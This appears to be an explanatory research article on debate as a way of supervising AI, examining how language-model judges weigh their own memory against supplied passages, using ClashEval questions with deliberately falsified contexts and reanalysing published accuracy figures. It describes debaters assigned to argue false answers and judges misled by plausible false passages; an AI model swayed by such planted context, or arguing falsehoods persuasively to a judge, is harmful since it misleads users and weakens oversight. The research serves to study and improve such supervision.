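# How a language-model judge's own knowledge and the length of a debate shape its verdict

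## Debate, judges and the two sources of an answer

In a judged debate, two AI models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, usually a third model, reads the exchange and picks the winning answer. Researchers study debate as a way to supervise AI systems and get true answers from them. For example, two models might debate in which year a census recorded 35 people living in Lukhi, a village in Iran. The right answer is 2006. A language model may recall this from its training but also receive a passage about Lukhi in which an experimenter has changed the year to 1966. One debater can then argue for 1966 from the passage, and the other for 2006 from memory.

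Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, staged debates of this sort with five language models. The judges leaned towards the remembered answer after one round of argument, but towards the passage after three or five rounds, whether the passage was right or wrong.

### Debate as a way of supervising AI

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to maximise its chance of winning.

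Those rules don't directly reward honesty, so the proposal depends on a further claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent that lies will tend to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and honest argument becomes the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of attack and reply, not a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali. The hope is that when both sides pick their strongest moves, this line is good evidence about the lines they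 left out, much as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

An analogy from complexity theory shows more exactly what extra turns add to a debate. It replaces the human judge with a fast (polynomial-time) checking procedure H. Without debate, the only questions that can be settled are those H can answer alone. If one agent may supply a statement x about a question q, debate can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H accepts (q, x)?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H accepts (q, x, y)?", and each further turn adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of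 memory. A longer debate can therefore settle more than a short one in this idealised setting, which assumes optimal play and a judge that checks the final step reliably.

The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and committed to different labels, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the true label won 88.9% of the time when the debaters picked the six pixels. The program defending the false label could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues made this a general condition: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie." The Lukhi debate doesn't meet that condition, because the debater who argues for 1966 can accurately quote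 a passage that is false.

In the original game, unlike in most later experiments, neither agent has to defend a falsehood. Both agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Later experimenters usually assign the sides because they want to know what happens when one side is wrong. One concern already listed in the 2018 paper is that a judge might keep believing whatever it believed at the start.

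### Consensus debate and consultancy

Papers on debate between language models define the term in different ways. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 papers on the subject in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition. Some of the definitions they collected include a judge who manages the exchange, while others require only that several models discuss a question over several rounds.

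The best-known version of debate without a judge comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In this method, known as consensus debate, several copies of one model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and the cycle repeats until the copies agree or the rounds run out. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on short arithmetic problems rose to 81.8%, from 67.0% for a single copy. No copy has a side to defend, and the copies tended to agree readily. Prompting them to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. The copies usually converged, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which they then affirmed with confidence.

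Consensus debate and judged debate can therefore fail in different ways. A consensus debate goes wrong when the participants persuade one another of a wrong answer. In a judged debate, the judge can reach the wrong verdict even if the advocates hold their positions to the end.

In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent. This is close to asking a chatbot for advice. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found that both human and model judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had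 a strong reason to bring up.

The advantage of debate depends on who can read the source text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) briefly reviews the history of these experiments and reports that early short debates without full access to the source text did not make judges more accurate on a reading-comprehension test. Debate beat consultancy once the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not. In those experiments, the hidden text was a reliable guide to the answer.

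### Parametric knowledge and context

A language model can draw on two sources when it answers. Parametric knowledge is what it has learned in training and can recall with no document in front of it; the name refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Context, in the sense used here, is the passage supplied along with the question. The answer the model gives to the question alone is its prior answer, and the answer the passage supports is the context answer. A knowledge conflict is a case in which the two differ. (The research literature uses the term more widely. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two other types: passages that contradict each other, and training data that left a model with inconsistent memories.)

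Many products routinely create such conflicts through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The technique is used because a model's training doesn't cover events after a certain date, some of what it learned is outdated, and it recalls obscure facts poorly even when they haven't changed.

Retrieved passages can also be unreliable or conflict with one another. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article. They also cite a benchmark in which 57% of web queries retrieved paragraphs that contradicted one another.

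It would be convenient to settle the matter with a rule, such as "always believe the passage". Pham Van and Tran show why no fixed rule can be best everywhere. Score a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, and let π be the share of passages that are right. A rule that ignores π has an expected score of

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

where S(1) is its average score when passages are right and S(0) its average when they are wrong. This is a straight line in π. Always following the passage scores 2π − 1. Always following memory scores 2m − 1, if memory is right in a share m of cases and its accuracy has nothing to do with the quality of the passage. With m at 0.6, memory scores 0.2 throughout, while the passage rule scores 0.8 when nine passages in ten are right and −0.4 when only three in ten are. A reader who wants to do well in both settings needs an estimate of how often passages are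 right, plus some evidence about which source is right in the case at hand. Knowing that the two sources disagree does not help, because disagreement looks the same from either side. A judge whose lean depended only on the number of rounds would be swapping one fixed rule for another.

### The ClashEval benchmark

The debates in the 2025 study used questions from a benchmark that Wu, Wu and Zou built to measure this choice (*ClashEval*, 2024). It has just under 1,300 questions in six areas. The drug-dosage questions come from a medical reference site, the news questions come from Associated Press stories of March 2024, and those on Olympic records, dates, personal names and places come from Wikipedia. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

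Wu and colleagues then falsified the passages in graded steps. They multiplied numerical answers by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years in steps of 20, up to a century in either direction. They distorted names and places to three degrees. Bob Green became the plausible Rob Greene, then the invented Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface. Miami became Fort Lauderdale, then Marisole, then Miameme. A passage with its original, correct answer is a standard context, and one with a substituted wrong answer is a perturbed context.

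Each model answered every question first without a passage and then with the original and altered versions of its passage. The informative cases are those in which exactly one source, the model's prior answer or the passage, was right. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover questions where the prior answer was right and the passage wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Adopted the false context answer | Kept its correct prior answer | Adopted the correct context answer |
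|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

The models readily corrected their wrong answers when given a right passage, but when a false passage contradicted a right answer, most of them adopted the false answer nearly as often as they kept their own, or more often. Wu and colleagues also report "context bias" figures exactly half as large as these rates of adopting false answers (30.4% for GPT-4o), which would be consistent with a pool in which only half the cases included a false passage. On the news questions, GPT-4o answered 8.8% correctly from memory and 97.1% with the right passage, so ignoring passages altogether would lose most of that accuracy.

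Two things affected whether a model adopted a false answer. The first was plausibility. Models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the truth. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. Given a passage with 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. Given a passage with 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, which was still wrong, so rejecting an implausible passage helps only if the model remembers the correct answer.

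Wu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in its prior answer, using the average probability it assigned to the words of that answer. In all six subject areas, the higher this probability was, the less often the model chose the passage over its prior answer. The effect was moderate. Where it was strongest, a 10-point increase in probability was associated with a drop of about 4.5 points in how often the model chose the passage.

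One correction compares the model's confidence with and without the passage, each ranked against its usual level, and keeps the more confident answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% in cases where only one source was right, but the model also kept a wrong prior answer more often, with the rate rising from 2.1% to 8.5% on the halved scale. When GPT-4o received four additional documents with each question, it adopted the false answer 38.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% without them. So a longer prompt does not by itself make a model more likely to adopt a false passage's answer.

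### Recent models

All six models have long since had successors, but the deference persists. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%. These rates are not directly comparable with ClashEval's, because they include many questions that the models could not answer anyway. But in a variant where the prompt restated the model's earlier answer, the rates on questions it had answered correctly were still 98.2% and 93.2%.

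Small changes in the set-up changed the results a lot. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer as an earlier turn, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer in 84.0% of cases and Claude in 85.1%, and both rates fell to about 71% for the best-known subjects. When told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%. Under the same instruction, the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence much more often, at 50.6% and 70.8%. For the closed models at least, following the passage looks like a default interpretation of the task that one sentence of instruction can reverse.

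*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports a similar default across several datasets. Recent models adopted the passage's answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose false claims are openly absurd. GPT and Claude models kept to their own knowledge most often. The effect of plausibility that Wu and colleagues found in 2024 is still there, and it is more troublesome because the dataset that misled models most was also the one where they least often mentioned any conflict.

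A model that fails to give the right answer can often still retrieve it. Pham Van and Tran tested Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, on questions it could answer correctly unaided. When they gave it a false context and permission to use its own knowledge, it answered 8.2% of them correctly. When they first had it write separate notes on what it knew about the facts in that context, then gave it those notes as it answered, it got 67.0% right. A debater who argues from memory does something similar for a judge by stating the remembered answer alongside the passage.

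Nearly all of this evidence concerns models reading alone, which tend to follow the passage. A model that grades others' answers may instead favor its own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a model's parametric knowledge may systematically bias its verdicts. After one round of debate, the judges in the 2025 study did lean towards memory, although the same models had mostly followed the passage when reading alone.

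## The experiment that varied the number of rounds

*When to Trust Context* mainly presents a new method for deciding when a model should believe a passage. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with existing ones, including judged debate, which they ran at three lengths.

### How each debate ran

One language model played every part. Zhou and colleagues first had it answer each question twice, once from the passage (the context answer) and once from memory (the prior answer). They then had two copies of the model debate, giving both the same instructions but assigning one to defend the context answer and the other the prior answer. With the altered passage about Lukhi, the first copy would argue for 1966 and the second for whatever year the model had recalled, which could be 2006 or could be another wrong year.

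After giving their initial answers, the debaters took turns to argue, challenge each other and defend their positions. The round count appears to exclude the initial answers, so in a one-round debate each side would give its answer and then take one further turn. Each message could be up to 300 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or a little over 200 words. After one, three or five rounds, a third copy of the model read the question, the passage and the full transcript, and picked the winning answer. It had to give its answer before a short justification, so it wrote out no reasoning before reaching a verdict.

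In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters are more capable than the judge. In this experiment, the judge could read the passage, and because it was the same model as the debaters, it presumably had the same memory. The debaters could change what the judge paid attention to, but they had no evidence that the judge lacked.

All the copies ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce nearly the same text. Unless the debaters knew how long their debate would last, a five-round debate should open much like the three-round debate on the same question. The three lengths are probably closer to one debate stopped at three points than to three separate debates.

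Zhou and colleagues don't report which debater spoke last, or whether they ever reversed the order. The order could matter, because earlier work had found that turn-by-turn debate can bias a judge towards the second speaker. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the experimenters therefore had both debaters write at the same time. They also showed each debate in both orders.

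The test set had 600 questions from ClashEval, half with standard contexts and half with perturbed ones. Zhou and colleagues scored the verdicts by exact match with the true answer. On perturbed contexts, the judge could be correct only if it chose the answer from the model's memory and that answer was right. Accuracy there therefore depends on the model's knowledge as well as on which source the judge chooses.

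The experiment covered five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. A full set of five-round debates with a local Llama model took about seven hours on three H100 graphics processors.

### Accuracy after one, three and five rounds

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The few-shot column gives results without a debate, for which the model saw four worked examples, then the question and passage, and wrote its own answer.

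| Model | Context | Few-shot, no debate | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Standard | 99.3 | 36.7 | 83.3 | 90.3 |
| | Perturbed | 9.0 | 24.0 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 99.3 | 70.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| | Perturbed | 42.3 | 57.3 | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Standard | 99.7 | 55.7 | 94.7 | 97.0 |
| | Perturbed | 16.3 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Standard | 98.7 | 61.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
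| | Perturbed | 43.0 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Standard | 98.7 | 56.7 | 92.3 | 93.3 |
| | Perturbed | 9.7 | 35.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |

The one-round results on standard contexts are the strangest here. Without a debate, every model got almost all of these questions right, since the answer was in the passage. As judges of a one-round debate, with the same passage available, GPT-3.5 got 36.7% right and even GPT-4o got only 70.0%, because the judges rejected correct passages in favour of wrong answers from their own knowledge.

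That suspicion helped when the passage was false. All five models did better on perturbed contexts after one round than they did alone, and Llama's accuracy rose from 9.7% to 35.7%.

By the third round, the judges mostly sided with the passage. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.0% when the passage was right and fell from 57.3% to 45.7% when it was wrong. Sonnet's accuracy changed more in both cases. Between the first round and the fifth, it rose from 61.7% to 99.3% with a correct passage and fell from 50.3% to 24.7% with a false one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that short debates reinforce judges' bias towards their prior knowledge, while longer ones risk leading them to accept false context.

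Most of the shift had happened by round three. GPT-4o's results and Haiku's results on perturbed contexts barely changed after that. Sonnet's accuracy on standard contexts had already risen 37.0 points, out of an eventual 37.7. The experiment had no two-round condition, so the shift could have come almost entirely in the second round or built up over the second and third. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen after ten rounds, though the curve already looks flat for most of these models.

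*When to Trust Context* states that accuracy on perturbed inputs declines with more rounds, which is true of the other four models throughout but of GPT-3.5 only up to round three. GPT-3.5's accuracy on perturbed contexts fell from 24.0% to 14.0% by round three, then rose to 17.0% at round five. The rise amounts to about nine questions out of 300, which may be noise. But its accuracy on standard contexts also rose over those two rounds, from 83.3% to 90.3%. If the judge had simply relied more on the passage, its accuracy would have risen on standard contexts and fallen on perturbed ones.

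Five rounds of debate also had mixed results compared with no debate. On perturbed contexts, four of the models did better after five rounds than they had alone, GPT-4o by 3 points and Llama by 16. Sonnet was much more vulnerable to the false passages after five rounds, scoring 24.7% against 43.0% alone. Debate wasn't the only difference between the two conditions, though. The model working alone had few-shot examples and composed its own answer, whereas the judge had to pick between two answers and, as far as the description goes, had no examples.

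The test set gives equal weight to right and wrong passages, and with that balance the two effects nearly cancel out for some models. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 63.7% after one round, 70.83% after three and 70.67% after five. It scored 70.80% when it read the passages without a debate.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a consensus debate on the same questions, with three copies of a model that all read the passage. The copies had up to five rounds to agree, and a majority vote settled any remaining split. No copy was assigned to defend the remembered answer. On standard contexts, every model followed the passage and got at least 97.3% correct. On perturbed contexts, Sonnet scored 47.3%, nearly twice its score in the five-round judged debates. Haiku (29.7%) and GPT-3.5 (20.3%) also did better than in the five-round judged debates, while GPT-4o and Llama did slightly worse. Assigning a debater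 to defend the remembered answer therefore did not reliably help a model use what it remembered.

A third comparison replaced debate with recursive criticism and improvement, a method in which one model answers, lists the faults in its answer, and then revises it. This lowered accuracy on perturbed contexts from 42.3% to 22.3% for GPT-4o and from 43.0% to 22.7% for Sonnet, the two models that had resisted false passages best when reading alone. It raised accuracy for the other three models. More text and more reflection can evidently make a capable model more likely to accept a false passage, even when no opponent is arguing for it.

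### Small and large errors in the passage

Zhou and colleagues divided the perturbed contexts into five groups by offset, the size of the change to the answer. They call an offset of 20 subtle, 40 mild, 60 moderate, and 100 or 200 blatant. Each group had 60 questions. The table shows accuracy after one round and after five.

| Model | Offset 20 | Offset 40 | Offset 60 | Offset 100 | Offset 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
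| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0 → 10.0 | 21.7 → 13.3 | 28.3 → 16.7 | 18.3 → 20.0 | 26.7 → 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.7 → 33.3 | 53.3 → 41.7 | 58.3 → 48.3 | 58.3 → 48.3 | 60.0 → 55.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.3 → 15.0 | 26.7 → 15.0 | 25.0 → 21.7 | 18.3 → 21.7 | 33.3 → 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 46.7 → 3.3 | 43.3 → 10.0 | 56.7 → 23.3 | 48.3 → 40.0 | 56.7 → 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.0 → 15.0 | 40.0 → 15.0 | 33.3 → 33.3 | 28.3 → 31.7 | 41.7 → 33.3 |

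The losses are concentrated at small offsets. Sonnet fell from 28 correct verdicts out of 60 to 2 at offset 20, but only from 34 to 28 at offset 200. All five models lost at least 13 points at offset 20, and none lost more than 10 at offset 200. At offset 100, three of the five gained one or two questions each.

After one round, by contrast, the size of the error made little difference. GPT-4o scored between 53.3% and 60.0% in every group. If the one-round judges had been rejecting the passage's claim because they found it implausible, they should have caught large errors much more often than small ones. Since the scores were nearly level, the judges seem more likely to have distrusted the passage in general. After five rounds, the judges did distinguish between large and small errors, but they now missed most of the small ones.

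Scores for detecting large errors stay fairly stable as the debate gets longer, but they aren't high. After five rounds at offset 200, they range from 25.0% for GPT-3.5 to 55.0% for GPT-4o, though Zhou and colleagues write that large errors remain "consistently detectable" however long the debate runs. Part of the shortfall comes from questions the model couldn't have answered from memory.

Zhou and colleagues also used a more direct measure that avoids that complication: how often the judge sided with the remembered answer, whether or not it was correct. When the error in the passage was small, GPT-3.5 and Sonnet sided with that answer in fewer than 20% of cases by the end of the debate.

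When Sonnet read alone, it answered 26.7% of the questions correctly at offset 20 and 63.5% at offset 200, but after judging five rounds of debate it answered only 3.3% and 46.7% correctly. Subtle errors already misled it when it read alone, and the debate removed most of its remaining resistance to them.

Zhou and colleagues don't define the unit of the offset, which limits how much one can read into the exact numbers. If the unit is years, offsets of 20, 40, 60 and 100 match shifts that Wu and colleagues made when they built the benchmark, but 200 lies outside their range of a century either way. If it is a percentage change, 20, 60, 100 and 200 match the factors by which they multiplied other numbers, but 40 doesn't. A mixture of the two would account for all five values, though names and places have no numerical distance. It is safest to treat the offsets as a ranking from small errors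 to large ones, without assuming that an offset of 200 is ten times as wrong as one of 20.

The second is that the groups contain different questions. Zhou and colleagues calculated an ideal score in which the model ignores every false passage and answers from memory. For Sonnet, this score is 50.0% at offset 20, 53.3% at offset 60 and 41.7% at offset 100. The false passages can't affect this score, so the questions must have varied in difficulty. (The ideal scores listed for Llama in this breakdown are identical to Haiku's, presumably through a copying error.) This problem affects comparisons between offsets, but not comparisons between rounds within one offset, where the questions stay the same.

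With only 60 questions per group, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Sonnet's drop at offset 20 is far too large to be due to sampling error, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be.

### How well the model knew the fact

Whether a model can resist a false passage should also depend on how well it knows the true answer. A single try is a poor test of this, since a model may give the right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked each question 32 times without the passage, at a temperature of 0.5 so that the answers could vary, with four worked examples in the prompt. The share of correct answers,

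sampled accuracy = (number of correct answers) / 32,

placed each question in one of four recall tiers for that model.

| Recall tier | Sampled accuracy | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 0.85 or more | 28 to 32 |
| Maybe known | 0.30 to just under 0.85 | 10 to 27 |
| Weakly known | above 0 but under 0.30 | 1 to 9 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

For example, if a model named St. Louis as the host of the 1904 Summer Olympics in 28 of 32 tries, its sampled accuracy would be 0.875 and the fact would count as highly known. If it correctly named the winner of the 1974 World Series in only 6 of 32 tries, that fact would count as weakly known.

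Zhou and colleagues then gave the models perturbed contexts, without any debate, and recorded how often they adopted the false answer. This rate fell quickly as the offset grew for highly known facts, but stayed above 70% even at the largest offsets for weakly known and unknown facts. The pattern was similar across six models. A model needs some knowledge of the right answer to recognize that a false one is far off. If it has no information about when a census took place, for example, it may be able to rule out only an impossible year such as 2106.

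Adopting a false answer lowers accuracy little in the unknown tier, because the model's own answer would have been wrong too. Accuracy drops more on facts that the model can recall, but too weakly to keep its correct answer when a passage contradicts it.

Sorting facts in this way takes 32 queries per question and requires the true answer, which a deployed system doesn't have. The model's confidence in a single answer, measured from token probabilities much as in ClashEval, can serve as a substitute that needs fewer queries. When this confidence was 0.90 or higher, at least 88% of the questions were highly known, and at 0.95 or higher more than 95% were. Token probabilities aren't available for Anthropic's Claude models, so Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 further answers from them and counted how many agreed with the first. SR-DCR, the paper's new method, relies on this kind of confidence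 score. The sorting and the confidence score can disagree, since a model may be confident in a wrong answer, or may have learned a fact but produce it only some of the time.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the debate verdicts by offset but not by recall tier, so the published figures don't show how reliably Sonnet recalled the 26 correct answers that its judge abandoned at offset 20. They may have been mostly facts that Sonnet recalled unreliably, in which case giving way to a plausible passage would be understandable. They may also have included facts that Sonnet gave correctly nearly every time it was asked, and abandoning those would be a much more serious failure.

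### Later versions and newer models

Zhou and colleagues posted the paper on 6 June 2025 and had not revised it by September 2025. No one appears to have published a replication of the round-count experiment or a version of it with models released in 2026. The five models it used date from January 2024 to February 2025, which makes them old for this field, and their successors may well react differently to a long debate.

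Several experiments from 2026 partly resemble the original. In *Debate-of-Thoughts*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) also had a single model debate conflicts between a passage and its own memory. The model lists the competing answers and notes whether each comes from a document or from memory. It argues for and against every answer, then scores each from 0 to 1 on evidence, logic and source reliability, and the answer with the highest total is selected.

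In one test, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B received only false passages. It answered 24.1% of one set of questions correctly when it just read the passages, compared with 49.9% when it had no passages and answered from memory. With the internal debate, it answered 47.3% correctly. This fits the finding that a brief debate protects against false passages. However, the scores appear to come from a version of the model that Li and colleagues had trained on example debates, keeping only those that ended in the right answer, so the training may explain part of the improvement. Each candidate also received just one argument for and one against, and the main results don't show what a third or fifth round would have done.

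In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used a current model and more than one round. Three copies of GPT-5.5 read a claim and a supplied text, and decided whether the text supported the claim. In the second round, they read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts. Most second-round arguments added very little to the first-round ones. But the models never had to decide whether to believe the text, because a false text can still support a false claim.

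*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured what each judge believed before the debate began. Its judges included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It fixed the length at three turns per debater and supplied no passage. The results are evidence about whether argument can overturn a judge's prior belief, but they can't show whether the effect depends on the number of rounds.

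A recent test by Jeripity Venkata is a closer counterpart to the recall tiers. It sorted the 450 questions into three groups by how many people visit the Wikipedia page on the subject, a rough proxy for how often the fact appears in a model's training data. When given a false sentence with no other prompting, GPT-5.5 adopted its answer on 99.3% of questions about the least-visited subjects and 98.7% of those about the most-visited. Popularity therefore made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, whereas the older models had resisted false passages about facts they knew well. Only Llama 4 Maverick still showed a clear gap, at 94.7% for the least-visited subjects and 72.0% for the most-visited.

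GPT-5.5 also showed the gap when its own answer appeared earlier in the conversation. It then switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the least-visited subjects but only 71.0% of the most-visited. When told to rely on its own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence for 11.8% of the least-visited subjects and none of the most-visited, though these groups had only 33 or 34 questions each. So a newer model's knowledge seems to affect its answer mainly when something in the prompt leads the model to use it. A judged debate might do this, since one debater defends the judge's remembered answer in every turn. But the judge would read that answer as a debater's claim, not as its own earlier statement. Jeripity Venkata also found no clear gap between obscure and famous subjects when the prompt only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer.

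## What the accuracy figures show about the judge

As debates got longer, the judges' accuracy rose on correct passages and fell on incorrect ones. This would happen if the judges only became more willing to accept any passage. The same would happen if they also became better at telling correct passages from incorrect ones, as long as their willingness to accept passages grew enough to hide the improvement. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because it also depends on how many answers the model already knew. The calculations below start from figures published in *When to Trust Context*, but don't appear in the paper.

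### How often the judge accepted each kind of passage

Let k be the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory. It equals the ideal score that Zhou and colleagues list for perturbed contexts. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, k is 0.477, or 143 of 300 questions.

When the passage is right, the remembered answer may be right as well, and then the two sides agree. Otherwise the judge must accept the passage to be correct. Call the rate at which it does so a. If agreement always leads to the right verdict, then

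standard accuracy = k + (1 − k)a.

Let b be the rate at which the judge accepts a wrong passage over a correct remembered answer. Then

perturbed accuracy = k(1 − b).

After one round, Sonnet's standard accuracy was 0.617, so a = (0.617 − 0.477) / 0.523, or about 0.27. The judge accepted only about a quarter of the right passages that contradicted its memory. That rate rose to 0.97 after three rounds and 0.99 after five. The rate for false passages, b, was 0.37 after three rounds and 0.48 after five. The judge already accepted nearly all the right passages by round three, so almost all of the later change came from accepting more false ones.

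The equations fail for Sonnet and GPT-4o at round one because they give a negative b. GPT-4o got 57.3% of the perturbed questions right although its k is only 50.0%, which makes b −0.15. Sonnet's b is −0.06. Sonnet got eight more questions right than its k implies, which could be noise, but GPT-4o got 22 more. GPT-4o's judge must have reached some right answers that the ideal score counts as unknown to the model. Perhaps a debater recalled a better answer while arguing, or the remembered answer used in the debate differed from the one used for the ideal score.

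Answers that match neither the model's prior answer nor the passage can also distort these rates. Wu and colleagues measured close equivalents of 1 − a and b directly, by checking which source a model's answer matched. When only the prior answer was right, between 6.5% (GPT-4o) and 26.3% (Llama-3) of the models' final answers matched neither source. The equations for b would count all of these answers as if the model had accepted the false passage.

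### Telling passages apart and being ready to accept them

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two abilities. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart. The *criterion* is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gives the standard illustration: changing the rewards for each answer moves a person's criterion but leaves sensitivity alone, while a blurrier stimulus lowers sensitivity. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, an experiment on human vision, uses the usual formulas, which for the debate judge become

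d′ = z(a) − z(b) and c = −½[z(a) + z(b)].

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. A judge that accepts right and wrong passages equally often has a d′ of 0, whether it accepts nearly all of them or nearly none. A lower c means the judge accepts passages more readily.

Sonnet's d′ is about 2.3 after both three rounds (1.95 + 0.33) and five rounds (2.24 + 0.04), while c falls from −0.81 to −1.10. On these figures, the two extra rounds made Sonnet more willing to accept passages but no better at judging them.

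The table gives the same calculation for the other models. It omits Llama because the published k for Llama is identical to Haiku's. The "reading alone" column uses the few-shot scores, which were measured without a debate.

| Model | Measure | Reading alone | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | a (right passages accepted) | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| | b (wrong passages accepted) | 0.10 | below 0 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
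| | d′ | 3.2 | – | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | a | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| | b | 0.15 | below 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| | d′ | 3.2 | – | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | a | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| | b | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| | d′ | 2.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | a | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| | b | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| | d′ | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

GPT-4o hardly changed after round three. Between rounds three and five, GPT-3.5 accepted more right passages and fewer wrong ones, so the odd rise in both of its accuracy scores looks like a real improvement in telling the two apart. Haiku's smaller rise over those rounds could be chance.

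The negative values at round one would mean that Haiku and GPT-3.5 accepted false passages more readily than true ones, which is hard to believe. More likely, the equations don't hold here either. In a one-round debate, some answers the judge had remembered correctly may have been scored as wrong whether the passage was true or false, because the judge gave a third answer or worded the right one in a way that exact matching rejected. This would make a look too low and b too high. If it happened to 13% of those answers for GPT-3.5, or 19% for Haiku, that would be enough to put the judge at chance. Even from that starting point, both models were better at telling true passages from false ones by round three.

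Whether Sonnet's discrimination improved between rounds one and three is unknown, because its one-round d′ depends on what value replaces its b of zero. Researchers often add half a case to the count when a rate is exactly zero, which would give Sonnet a one-round d′ of about 2.1, close to its later value. But if b were really 0.10, with third answers making up the difference, d′ would be only 0.7.

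At the end of the debate, none of the four judges had a higher d′ than the same model reading alone. The clearest case is Sonnet, which accepted about one in ten false passages when reading alone and nearly half of them after five rounds. The worked examples in the few-shot prompt may explain some of this. Still, the later rounds look more like a partial recovery from a bad first round than steady progress.

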